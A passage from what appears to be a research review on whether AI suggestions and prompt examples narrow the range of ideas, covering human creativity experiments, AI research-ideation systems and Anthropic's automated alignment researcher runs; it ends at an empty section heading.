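These results conflict less with the avatar experiment than they seem to, partly because they are based on ratings of novelty, relevance and complexity, while the avatar experiment counted copied features and types of sketch. People can produce work that others rate as more novel but that is also more similar to other people's work, as happened with the stories written with GPT-4. The avatar participants had also seen an example that their prompts could reintroduce. *Inkspire* (2025), which introduces a sketching tool, describes the experimental findings on generative AI and design fixation as contradictory.

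### Working without the AI afterwards

People may carry an idea or a way of thinking from the AI into their next task. Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, asked 460 people for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. For each of the first three objects, one group received seven ideas from GPT-4o, another received seven general strategies, and a third received nothing. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for a new object without help.

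In this last task, the list of ideas had no significant effect on the originality of people's ideas or on how much each person's ideas varied. It also had no clear effect on variety while people could see it. Participants entered about five ideas per object although they could have copied seven, and their ideas scored lower for originality than GPT-4o's, so they apparently preferred their own. The task was also open, and the meta-analysis found weaker effects in open tasks.

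People who had seen the strategies later produced less original ideas than people who had received nothing, and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. They may have kept applying the same few strategies to the new object. However, a second experiment, with 640 people, used word puzzles that each had one correct answer. When people who had received guidance from GPT-4o later worked on their own, their solve rate was about 11 percentage points lower. Guidance may therefore have distracted or tired people as well as narrowing their ideas.

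Longer use may have a more lasting effect. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students through a seven-day experiment, with a follow-up 30 days later. ChatGPT improved its users' creative performance over five days, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without it. Their ideas also became increasingly similar, and this similarity was still present at the follow-up. With so few students, the finding needs replication. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect across studies, but Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, notes that this part of their analysis used only a few studies.

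### Thinking alone first

If early suggestions anchor people, writing down their own ideas before opening the chatbot might help. *Timing Matters* (2025) studied 60 writers, comparing those who used a language model from the start with those who thought alone first. Those who used it from the start had ideas closer to the model's, with an average similarity score of 0.90 compared with 0.65. They also produced fewer supporting ideas (3.9 compared with 5.6), although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .063).

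Part of the lower similarity is automatic, because people can't copy a model they haven't consulted yet. The order made no significant difference to the diversity of people's ideas. Thinking alone first therefore seems to preserve people's own contributions, but there is no evidence here that it widens the range of ideas each person considers. People can also fixate on their own first idea, although this matters less in a group whose members start with different ideas.

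In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, participants first brainstormed without AI for up to five minutes, but the AI-assisted stories were still more alike than the unaided ones. A short period of brainstorming without AI is therefore not a complete remedy. The experiment cannot show whether it helped, because every participant did it. Experiments have also rarely varied the stage at which a person joins work that an AI mostly does, according to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026).

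### Varied and less finished suggestions

A different approach is to change what the model suggests. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that using several distinct AI personas preserved the diversity of people's collective output. This fits the results from models working alone, where ordinary personas made sessions less alike. Letting people choose among different chatbots may not be enough, because Dolan, Wenger and Kenett found that 22 commercial chatbots gave more similar answers to creativity tests than 102 people did.

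*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tests a technique that pushes a model's text away from its usual phrasing. The technique increased the diversity of the model's outputs by 85% to 167%, depending on the task. Sixteen regular users of AI also rated the outputs as more useful and coherent. Eleven of them said they would use the strongest version for several tasks, compared with three for the ordinary systems. These results don't show whether people who use the outputs produce more varied work themselves.

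Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues recommend blurred, partial or abstract images, because a highly finished picture is easy to copy and leaves little to add. Similarly, *Inkspire* turns generated designs into lower-resolution images for people to sketch from. The recommendation is plausible, since a written description of a grabber caused less copying than a picture of it. But abstract suggestions can still reduce variety. GPT-4o's strategies did so, while its less abstract list of ideas did not.

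Few experiments address the question directly. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies and found none that explored ways to control whether a model gives ready-to-use ideas or material that prompts people to think. A blurred image and a general strategy also differ in more than how abstract they are, because the strategy is an instruction about how to think.

### Whether users notice repetition

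People could correct for repetitive suggestions if they noticed them. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, ten novice designers used GPT-4o and Midjourney to design office chairs, then gave interviews. Seven noticed repetition or similarities in GPT-4o's ideas, and eight noticed them in Midjourney's. One kept seeing words such as "modular", "adaptive" and "sensors", even for chairs based on yoga balls. The interviewers asked directly about repetition, so fewer designers might have mentioned it unprompted.

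Those who noticed did not always act. Only two of the ten changed the image prompts that ChatGPT wrote for them, and most copied the prompts into Midjourney unchanged. Some said they paid little attention to the prompts and judged only the final picture. But a designer with six years' experience rejected all of ChatGPT's ideas as too futuristic and developed his own.

The interviews are also about repetition within one person's session, whereas the experiments on writing and ideas mostly found similarity between different people's work, which a single user cannot see. Anderson and colleagues think users might resist the effect if they knew what the model usually suggests for similar tasks, but their experiment did not test this.

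## Studies of AI systems that propose research ideas and hypotheses

Systems built to propose research ideas often read dozens of examples before they write anything. Few studies of these systems include a condition without examples, so most of the evidence on whether examples narrow the range of proposals is indirect.

### Where examples enter a research system

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, built an early system of this kind on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It proposed new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as coding and safety. For each topic it searched for up to 120 papers and ranked them by relevance and interest. The prompt for new ideas then contained three kinds of example:

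- six sample proposals, which the researchers had written by summarising published papers
- the titles and abstracts of ten papers, drawn at random from the top of the ranking
- the titles of all the ideas the system had already produced, with an instruction not to repeat them

The system always had a fixed set of samples, a changing set of papers and a list of ideas to avoid, so the study cannot separate their effects, which could differ. The comparison with human experts does not help separate them either, because the experts also received a sample proposal.

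Other systems use past work differently. The AI Scientist, which also runs experiments and writes papers, is given its own earlier ideas in full but no literature when it generates new ones. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) distilled 1,947 accepted and rejected conference papers into 15 cards, each describing a general research strategy with precedents and common ways of failing. On 100 research problems, model judges rated the resulting proposals higher in quality than those from Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 without the cards. Without the cards, GPT-5.5's proposals scored high on novelty but much lower on quality. The system also searches the literature and checks its own proposals, so the cards may not account for all of the improvement.

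### Four thousand ideas, mostly duplicates

Si and colleagues had their system write 4,000 ideas per topic and instructed it to avoid near-copies. They then removed any idea whose embedding similarity to another was 0.8 or more, which left only about 5%, or roughly 200 per topic.

The percentage of distinct ideas depends heavily on how many ideas the system wrote. If a model drew from 200 equally likely ideas, its first 200 attempts would contain about 127 different ones, or 63%, while 4,000 attempts would contain practically all 200, which is only 5% of the total. The 2024 result therefore suggests that the system was running out of ideas, but not that a user who asked for ten ideas would have received mostly duplicates. All the proposals also followed one format, which tends to raise the similarity of their embeddings.

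The same system's selected ideas nevertheless scored higher for novelty in blind reviews by 79 researchers than the ideas of 49 experts, who wrote one each.

### Seeds from the same field, from other fields and at random

PaperGym, which Choi and Song (2026) describe in *Read, Grep, and Synthesize*, is the closest test of how examples affect research ideas. It uses a library of 1,167 seeds from 446 papers in seven fields of machine learning, such as robotics, speech and computer vision. Each seed is a short summary of a problem and the method that a paper proposed for it. GPT-5 proposed a method for each of 30 research problems under four conditions: with no seeds, with 21 from the problem's own field, with up to 21 from a search across all seven fields, and with 21 chosen at random. For the cross-field search, the system restated the problem in the vocabulary of each field and retrieved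 the three seeds closest to each version.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each method separately, with access to a search engine for published papers, and also compared methods in pairs.

| Seeds in the prompt | Average novelty (1–5) | Average coherence (1–5) | Novelty comparisons with the cross-field method: won, lost, tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 3.63 | 12, 18, 0 |
| Same field | 4.07 | 3.47 | 9, 20, 1 |
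| Cross-field | 4.13 | 3.33 | – |
| Random | 4.13 | 3.33 | 16, 14, 0 |

Cross-field seeds beat same-field seeds on novelty in 67% of the problems and lost in 30%. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = .06), and the advantage over no seeds is even weaker (p = .36). Cross-field seeds had no advantage over random seeds (47% to 53%). When Choi and Song added a step that let GPT-5 revise methods with low novelty scores, the cross-field and random conditions each won 15 comparisons.

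The results fit the prediction that varied examples narrow a search less than similar ones do, but they don't show that same-field seeds caused fixation. The judge never directly compared ideas generated from same-field seeds with ideas generated without seeds, and the same-field ideas had slightly higher average novelty. The product-idea experiments also found a benefit from varied examples when each request contained a different existing idea.

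The cross-field seeds may have tied with random seeds more because of the search than because of GPT-5. The judge rated the relevance of the cross-field seeds at 1.73 out of 5 on average, where 2 means that a seed shares only a broad area with the problem. The search had therefore found seeds that were nearly unrelated to the problems, as a random draw would. GPT-5 still made somewhat better use of the cross-field seeds. It credited a seed without using it in only one of the 30 problems, compared with eight in the random condition.

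One problem concerned a training method in which a model predicts hidden parts of its data. The task was to extend the method to graphs and sensor readings. Without seeds, GPT-5 combined standard components from existing work on the method. With cross-field seeds, it used a robotics technique for sensors that report at irregular times. The judge considered this version more novel but preferred the one without seeds for coherence and for how well it addressed the problem. Average coherence also fell as average novelty rose. The methods proposed without seeds also won 15 of the 21 decided comparisons on how well they addressed the problem (p = .08).

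The novelty scale may favour mixed seeds. A combination of known techniques scores 4 out of 5 if the judge's search does not find it in earlier work, and combinations from distant fields are rare whether or not they are useful. GPT-5 wrote only one method per problem in each condition, so the experiment measures the novelty of single ideas, not the range of ideas GPT-5 would produce with each kind of seed.

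### Five systems on forty topics

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, measured the range of ideas. They gave five systems the same 40 scientific topics, from quantum optics to disaster management, and asked for five ideas on each. Three models rated every idea for originality and feasibility, and compared every pair in each set of five to score how distinct the ideas were. The systems ran on two models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2.

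The Research Ideation Agent is a version of the system by Si and colleagues that doesn't generate ideas in bulk. Yu and colleagues' system, the Creative AI Researcher (CAR), builds a network of problems, methods and results from up to 20 papers, then develops an idea over several steps. The last row of the table is a simpler version of CAR that proposes each idea in one step from the same papers. Each cell gives two scores out of 10, first on GPT-5.4 and then on GLM-5.2.

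| System | Examples it reads | Originality | Feasibility | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | 6.4, 5.6 | 4.4, 3.8 | 6.2, 7.9 |
| The AI Scientist | Its own earlier ideas | 4.7, 5.7 | 7.9, 6.3 | 6.2, 6.9 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Papers it searches for | 6.1, 6.3 | 6.0, 5.4 | 7.1, 7.5 |
| Research Ideation Agent | Sample proposals, and papers for about half the ideas | 7.2, 6.5 | 4.4, 3.4 | 8.0, 8.7 |
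| CAR | A network built from papers | 6.8, 6.9 | 5.0, 4.6 | 8.3, 8.8 |
| CAR, one step | The same network | 6.5, 6.8 | 5.1, 4.8 | 8.2, 9.1 |

The closest test of the papers' effect is to compare the plain prompt, which included no papers, with the one-step version of CAR, which did. Distinctness, originality and feasibility were all higher with the papers, and the gain in distinctness was 2.0 points on GPT-5.4 and 1.1 on GLM-5.2. The instructions also differed, so the papers may not explain the whole gain. But there is no sign that giving a model 20 papers on a topic made its ideas more alike.

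The AI Scientist's ideas were no more distinct than those from the plain prompt on GPT-5.4 and clearly less distinct on GLM-5.2, even though it had access to its earlier ideas. In the experiments on stories and everyday requests, access to earlier answers had made new ones more varied. But this access is not the only difference between the two, because The AI Scientist tends to propose studies and datasets, whereas the plain prompt nearly always produces new methods.

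No system led on both originality and feasibility. The Research Ideation Agent, whose prompt encourages unconventional ideas, had the highest originality on GPT-5.4 and the lowest feasibility on both models. All these scores are rough. On a separate set of proposals with expert ratings, the models' originality scores correlated at only 0.36 to 0.38 with the experts' novelty scores, although the experts also did not agree closely with one another.

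### The same directions with different methods

A set of distinct ideas may still leave out those that human researchers would have had. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and comparing their proposals with papers from 2026. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in total.

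The main score was the share of the 2026 papers' content that at least one proposal matched, with rare matches weighted more heavily. The researchers also scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human baseline. On average, the agents reached only 18% of that baseline. They did somewhat better on the literature they cited, at 26%.

The gap was largest in the details of the method. In automated research, for instance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an assigned topic reached 18% of the human level for the problems it chose, 10% for its approaches and 3% for its research plans. The older Llama 4 Scout stayed at roughly a third of the human level on all three. It matched more human ideas than the other five models did, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, so a close match to human ideas is not a sign of quality.

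Two proposals can address the same problem in different ways, as an example from machine learning systems shows. Some language models consist of many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Fetching an expert that is not in fast memory causes delays. In a 2026 paper, researchers trained the component that selects experts to favour recently used ones. One proposal from Qwen3.8-27B was to leave the language model unchanged and predict which experts it would need, so that the computer could fetch them early. A second proposal from Qwen3.8-27B matched the researchers' approach.

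DeepSeek-V4-Flash's agents explored widely, but in different places from human researchers. When the model wrote as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers, and its agents could read one another's earlier proposals, it used 3,441 different combinations of task and method, compared with 2,871 in the papers. Yet it covered only about half of the papers' combinations. The human researchers also had an advantage, because they could react to events and results from 2026 that the agents could not see.

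Zhong and colleagues varied how much information the agents had about their area, which gives some evidence about the effect of examples. Some agents received only a description of the area. Others also received an assigned topic, a starting direction like those researchers give to agents working on alignment. A third group had an assigned topic and could look up proposals other agents had written in an earlier round. The table gives the diversity of ideas from two of the models, averaged over the four areas, on a scale from 0 to 100. The human papers scored 86.

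| | Area only | Assigned topic | Assigned topic and other agents' proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 | 67 | 69 |
| K2 Horizon | 53 | 80 | 81 |

Assigning topics raised diversity a great deal, while access to other agents' proposals changed it very little. Comparing agents with and without that access is nearly a test of the effect of examples, and it shows neither fixation nor much benefit. But agents wrote the first 150 of each group's 300 proposals in a round with no earlier proposals to read, so the test would miss a modest effect in either direction. In another condition, agents had no assigned topic but could see a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, with their shares of recent papers. The list did not generally increase diversity. Llama 4 Scout's ideas were less varied with the list than without it in three of the four areas and no different in the fourth.

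### Strong models that discard unusual seeds

D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, found that an unusual seed in a model's prompt often doesn't produce an unusual proposal, which suggests that models don't simply copy what is in their prompts. They wanted to use ideas from models that know little about a subject, hoping these would be free of its conventions. In one version, they trained a model with about a billion parameters on text from which they had removed almost everything about dental hygiene, then asked it to invent ways of cleaning teeth. One of its ideas was a "tongue stone" that a person pushes around the mouth with the tongue.

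Such ideas need work, so the researchers had a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turn each one into a practical proposal. They found that strong models tended to replace an unconventional seed with a more standard idea of their own. When a seed contained several ideas, the models tended to develop the most conventional one. In the final prompt, the researchers therefore told Gemini to keep the seed's core concept and, if there were several ideas, to develop the most surprising one. With those instructions, Gemini gave the tongue stone a porous coating containing a mineral found in tooth enamel.

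D'Ambrosio and colleagues mention this tendency as a reason for their instructions but do not report how often it occurred. It still runs counter to simple copying, because the prompt contained the seed and asked the model to develop it. The model's general preference for typical answers seems to have outweighed the example. On the Bayesian account, a single odd example is weak evidence when the model already assigns another answer a much higher probability. The final prompt also attributed the seed to someone unfamiliar with the subject. If earlier versions did so too, that label gave the model another reason to set the seed aside.

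A conventional seed would match the model's tendencies, so it probably carries a greater risk of fixation than an unusual one, which a user may have to insist on. With the instructions, the refined ideas kept much of their novelty. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the refined dental ideas more novel than refined ideas from an ordinary model of the same size, and about as feasible. A different technique made 7-billion-parameter models partly forget a subject, and their ideas also scored higher for novelty in three of four subjects. The exception was backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which may be too hard for models of that size to produce useful ideas about. Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the subject worked much less well, and the smaller model sometimes did not follow the instruction at all.

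### Whether variety improves the research

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss and colleagues, 2025) examines whether varied ideas lead to better research, using MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions. As Yu and colleagues note, the study found that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicts how well it performs. It also included a controlled experiment that changed how diverse an agent's ideas were, and greater diversity improved the agent's results. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, which could arise just because better models both think of more approaches and write better code. The experiment did not test whether examples reduce diversity.

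Competition tasks suit this strategy because an agent can keep the best of several attempts, which is harder when each idea takes weeks to carry out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a model. Other researchers then reviewed the finished projects without knowing the ideas' source. Model ideas had scored higher on novelty when reviewers saw only the proposals, but human ideas scored higher on many measures after they were carried out. Gains in judged novelty, such as those from PaperGym's mixed seeds, may therefore disappear once researchers carry out the ideas.

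Eleven reviewers in the study by Zhong and colleagues had similar doubts after reading 192 proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals that resembled a 2026 paper scored 15 points below the papers they resembled, while proposals that resembled none scored 26 points below comparable papers. Proposals that departed from what people do were thus judged weaker, but nobody carried them out, and reviewers may underrate approaches they have never seen work.

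*MLRC-Bench* (2025) tested a GPT-4o agent on machine learning research problems, where it worked from its own ideas, ideas from a system built on OpenAI's o1, or ideas from people. Neither outside source consistently improved the results. An agent of that generation may have been unable to implement a good idea.

With a stronger model, the source of the ideas did seem to matter. Yu and colleagues passed ideas from CAR to the part of The AI Scientist-v2 that runs experiments, with GPT-5.4 as the model. On eight machine learning tasks, CAR's results beat those of the other systems in 75% of comparisons, while The AI Scientist-v2 with its own ideas won 56%. On nine biomedical tasks the figures were 65% and 54%, and a human reference won 72%. CAR's ideas had been more distinct in the test on 40 topics, but they also differed in other ways, and each run developed only three ideas, so the comparison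 cannot show that variety caused the better results.

### Spreading ideas across a research community

Researchers who consult the same model may each receive a sensible suggestion that others have also received. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Even in this small trial, the suggestions were nearly the same within each of two pairs of researchers, and all four concerned how to measure uncertainty in medical image analysis.

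Their remedy, DivAlign, gives the model a more detailed profile of each researcher and asks for five candidate directions. The model then scores how well each candidate suits the researcher. DivAlign selects directions for the whole group one at a time, and each time picks the researcher and candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{fit} - \lambda \times \text{similarity to the closest direction already selected}$$

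Xu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.2. Suppose one candidate has a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.9 to a direction someone else has received, while another has a fit of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.4. Their values are 0.62 and 0.67, so DivAlign ranks the second higher.

The researchers tested the method on 95 people in five areas of AI. They measured how similar each suggestion was to the closest suggestion that anyone else received.

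| Method | Average similarity to the closest suggestion | Average fit |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile, one suggestion | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Detailed profile, one suggestion | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Detailed profile, best of five | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| DivAlign | 0.608 | 0.773 |

More detail about each person improved the fit but did not reduce the overlap. Asking for five directions in one reply and keeping the best reduced the overlap somewhat, and selecting for the whole group reduced it further with almost no loss of fit. Using a stronger model did not help: overlap in the best-of-five condition rose from 0.663 to 0.689 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidates instead of Claude Haiku 4.5.

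DivAlign coordinates suggestions after the sessions have proposed them, so no session can copy another's ideas. This is a practical advantage over showing each session what the others have proposed. But DivAlign can only choose among the candidates the model has written, and a model also scored their fit. In blind comparisons, 16 AI researchers more often preferred DivAlign's sets of suggestions to those from short profiles, for breadth, distinctness and quality. The people in the test did not receive or pursue the suggestions, so DivAlign's effect on an actual field is unknown.

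### Narrower topics in 41 million papers

Published science shows some evidence of narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; accepted by *Nature*) analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The study used a language model to identify the roughly 311,000 that applied AI, then converted papers into embeddings and measured how wide an area random batches covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The AI papers were also less evenly spread.

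Over the same period, individual scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers per year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. This resembles the experiment on short stories, where AI ideas improved each writer's ratings but made the stories more alike. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited. The overall range of research could still narrow if many scientists make similar novel choices.

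The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers. Science as a whole has not necessarily shrunk by that much, since AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total. Part of the difference could come from wording, because papers that use AI share terms such as "neural network" whatever their topic.

The study also can't show that examples caused the narrowing. Most of the AI in these papers consisted of older data-analysis tools, such as support vector machines and image-recognition networks, rather than language models. These tools have no prompt and don't suggest research ideas. Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists used AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to where they used it. Scientists may simply choose topics with enough data for their AI tools. Early results for the newest papers, which include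 work with language models, also suggest narrowing, but titles and abstracts don't show which examples the scientists or their models had seen.

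## Runs of automated alignment researchers

Published papers rarely record which ideas their authors dropped or which examples they had seen. Research agents leave a fuller record because software can log every idea, result and message. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used such agents to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. It calls them automated alignment researchers, or AARs. Each AAR proposes ideas, runs experiments and analyses the results.

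### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of that problem. A weak language model labels the training data for a stronger one, and researchers look for a way to train the strong model so that it does better than its teacher. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

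$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{score of the weak teacher}}{\text{score with true labels} - \text{score of the weak teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with true labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% then has a PGR of 0.5.

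In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, using a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but all nine could post findings to a forum and share code. They could send predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked.

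Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Part of that lead may come from the unlimited submissions, which let agents pick the methods and random seeds that happened to suit the test data. The researchers therefore tried two of the best methods on new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the top method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding.

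A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method combines the weak labels with the strong model's judgements to estimate which labels are right. On the production data, those judgements were too weak to correct many labels, possibly because the researchers had asked for them crudely. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

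### Nine agents with and without starting directions

Each agent in the team that reached a PGR of 0.97 received a different, deliberately vague starting direction to help the team explore different approaches. One agent was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to think about reweighting the data. A second team of nine agents had no starting directions. It progressed more slowly and finished with a lower PGR of a little under 0.69, which was still almost triple the human result.

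Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven method families, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the entropy of the families that the active agents were working on. The entropy collapsed only in the runs without directions, where the agents soon converged on a few families, including self-training.

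This is good evidence that a team of agents can lose its variety, but the study ran only one team in each condition. Its confidence bands come from resampling individual agents as if the nine were independent. The agents were reading the same forum, so one early success with self-training could have led several others to try it. A second team without directions might have crowded into a different family, or not crowded at all, and the bands do not reflect that uncertainty.

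The directions could also have helped by giving agents hints about where to look, apart from any variety they added. For example, telling an agent to look at a model's internal workings suggests that there is something useful to find there. A team in which all nine agents received the full list of directions would have the same hints, but no agent would be assigned to a particular area. Comparing that team with the directed one would show how much of the gain came from spreading out.

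Most importantly for the question of fixation, the study never varied the examples. Both teams had code for the published methods and could read the forum. The undirected agents may have copied what they read there, or they may have started with the same typical idea because they were copies of one model, as separate sessions did when they proposed fitness products. Running a team without a forum would help distinguish these explanations. If its agents still converged on self-training, forum posts could not be the cause.

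### Ideas written in advance

Wen and colleagues tried other arrangements while building the system. They describe the results as consistent across many development runs but not validated at full scale, and they give no figures.

In one arrangement, Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas before the agents started. The agents made much less progress than they did with vague directions. The researchers offer two explanations, neither of which is that the detailed examples caused fixation. First, the pool was heavily skewed towards a few approaches, again including self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Second, many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

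The skew existed before any agent read an idea, so it is a case of the sameness that models show without examples. Persisting with a failing idea is closer to fixation, although the setup required agents to commit to their ideas to some extent. A fairer test would spread the specific ideas evenly across the method families and let agents drop them at any time.

Wen and colleagues also argue against evolutionary selection, the approach behind program search. They accept that it can force variety by favouring neglected directions, but object that it uses only the final score. If an idea fails because training became unstable, evolutionary selection might drop the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training logs, find the fault, change a setting and try again.

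The argument is strongest when attempts are slow and leave informative logs, as was the case here, where one training run could take up to two hours. It is weaker for FunSearch, whose evaluator could score enormous numbers of programs. The two approaches could also be combined, with a selection rule deciding which family needs more work and an agent doing the debugging.

During development, the researchers tried giving agents access to other agents' work through a keyword search, through a search tool on a server, and by copying every finding into each agent's sandbox, where the agent could browse freely. Copying the findings worked best. Easier access to examples therefore seems to have improved the score, but the researchers do not report how it affected the variety of ideas.

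### Other research agents that settle on one approach

*ResearchGym* (2026) found similar crowding in agents working on five machine learning research tasks. Within each task, the agents gave their methods different names but kept proposing minor variations of the same approach, and more than 20 runs on one task all followed the same template. The agents rarely searched the literature for inspiration, although the prompt strongly encouraged it, so papers in the prompt probably don't explain most of this sameness.

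Separate runs can also get stuck in different places. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) maps the programs that research agents submit, placing programs close together if they work in similar ways. Each run tended to stay in one region, which the paper calls an idea basin, and to level off at its own score, although all the runs had the same model and starting point. An agent's early attempts therefore seem to influence where it keeps looking. This need not contradict the *ResearchGym* result. The map shows how solutions to one task differ, and runs in separate regions could still share a general template.

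In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents began with different choices and then converged. A measure of the difference between them rose to 0.48 when the second agent joined, then fell to about 0.13 as both settled on the same pretrained model. The paper attributes the convergence to their shared leaderboard, but that model also performed best, so the agents may simply have been exploiting a good result. The entropy of the settings under test, a measure of their variety, fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to 3.8 when "diversity budgets" pushed the agents to explore again.

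### Five agents with a shared literature survey

In a second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents many more examples. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents wrote training methods, each limited to about half an hour on one graphics processor. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, combined over three to five benchmarks.

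Before each run, four other agents surveyed the literature and wrote a recipe for every method they found. The five researchers shared this survey, a forum and a leaderboard that included the code of every scored method. Each researcher began every new proposal in a fresh session, keeping a file of what it had tried and the scores, but not the full text of its earlier work.

The agents converged strongly. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation. But the agents could still change methods. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and concealed uncertainty, they moved from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once the latter scored better, whereas an agent with a strong mental set would have kept to the first method.

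Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, and Anthropic reports that the agents mostly settled on methods the literature favours. But the literature could have influenced the agents through the survey in their context or through Claude's training data, which probably covers many of the same papers. Only the survey's influence would be example-induced fixation. The researchers removed parts of the system in single runs on sycophancy, and the table gives the best score after 150 methods.

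| What the five agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Survey, internet and forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |
| Survey and forum, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |

The scores were higher with the shared material than without it, so these runs show no sign that it hurt the search. But Chen and colleagues warn that scores from repeated runs under the same conditions differ by more than these gaps. They also report only scores. Counting the method families in these four runs would be an easy first test of whether the survey or the forum reduces variety.

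### Thirty ideas from human researchers

In the August study, Chen and colleagues also tested agents with and without ideas written by people. They recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who wrote 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. In 30 runs, the agents started from one of these ideas, and in another 30 they chose their own. The two groups of runs reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude in the abstract that current AARs "may not need guidance from experienced researchers".

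The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the ideas it tested were detailed. The paper calls them research directions, but each specified a training objective, data sources and a procedure. The agents had to implement their assigned idea faithfully before changing it, although they could later abandon it if something else clearly worked better. The result is therefore compatible with the April finding that vague directions helped, and it resembles the development-log finding that specific ideas did not help.

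Agents in the runs without a human idea still encountered human ideas, because they read the same literature survey as the other agents. The comparison therefore tests whether a person's choice of starting point is better than the agents' own choice. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it "does not test whether human ideas help".

A follow-up on jailbreaks measured variety as well as scores. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The researchers sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of the families over eleven methods at a time. Teams with five different ideas started with more variety than teams with one shared idea (1.9 bits compared with 1.5), but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three types of team were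 near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of eleven methods belong to the same family.

This comparison had seven teams of each type, so it is stronger evidence than the April one. Teams that shared one seed did not end up noticeably narrower than teams with no seed, so the seeds did not cause the collapse, but they did not prevent it either. The teams without a human idea had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error.

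It is unclear why different starting points preserved variety in April but not in August. The problem and the model had changed, and the August agents started from detailed ideas instead of broad areas. The human ideas may also have been close to what the agents would have tried anyway. On deception, for example, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to keep to its own honest answers under pressure. Every team also had the survey and the leaderboard, and these shared examples could have led them all to the same family of methods. Testing this would require running teams without the survey or the leaderboard.

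### Whether variety improved the score

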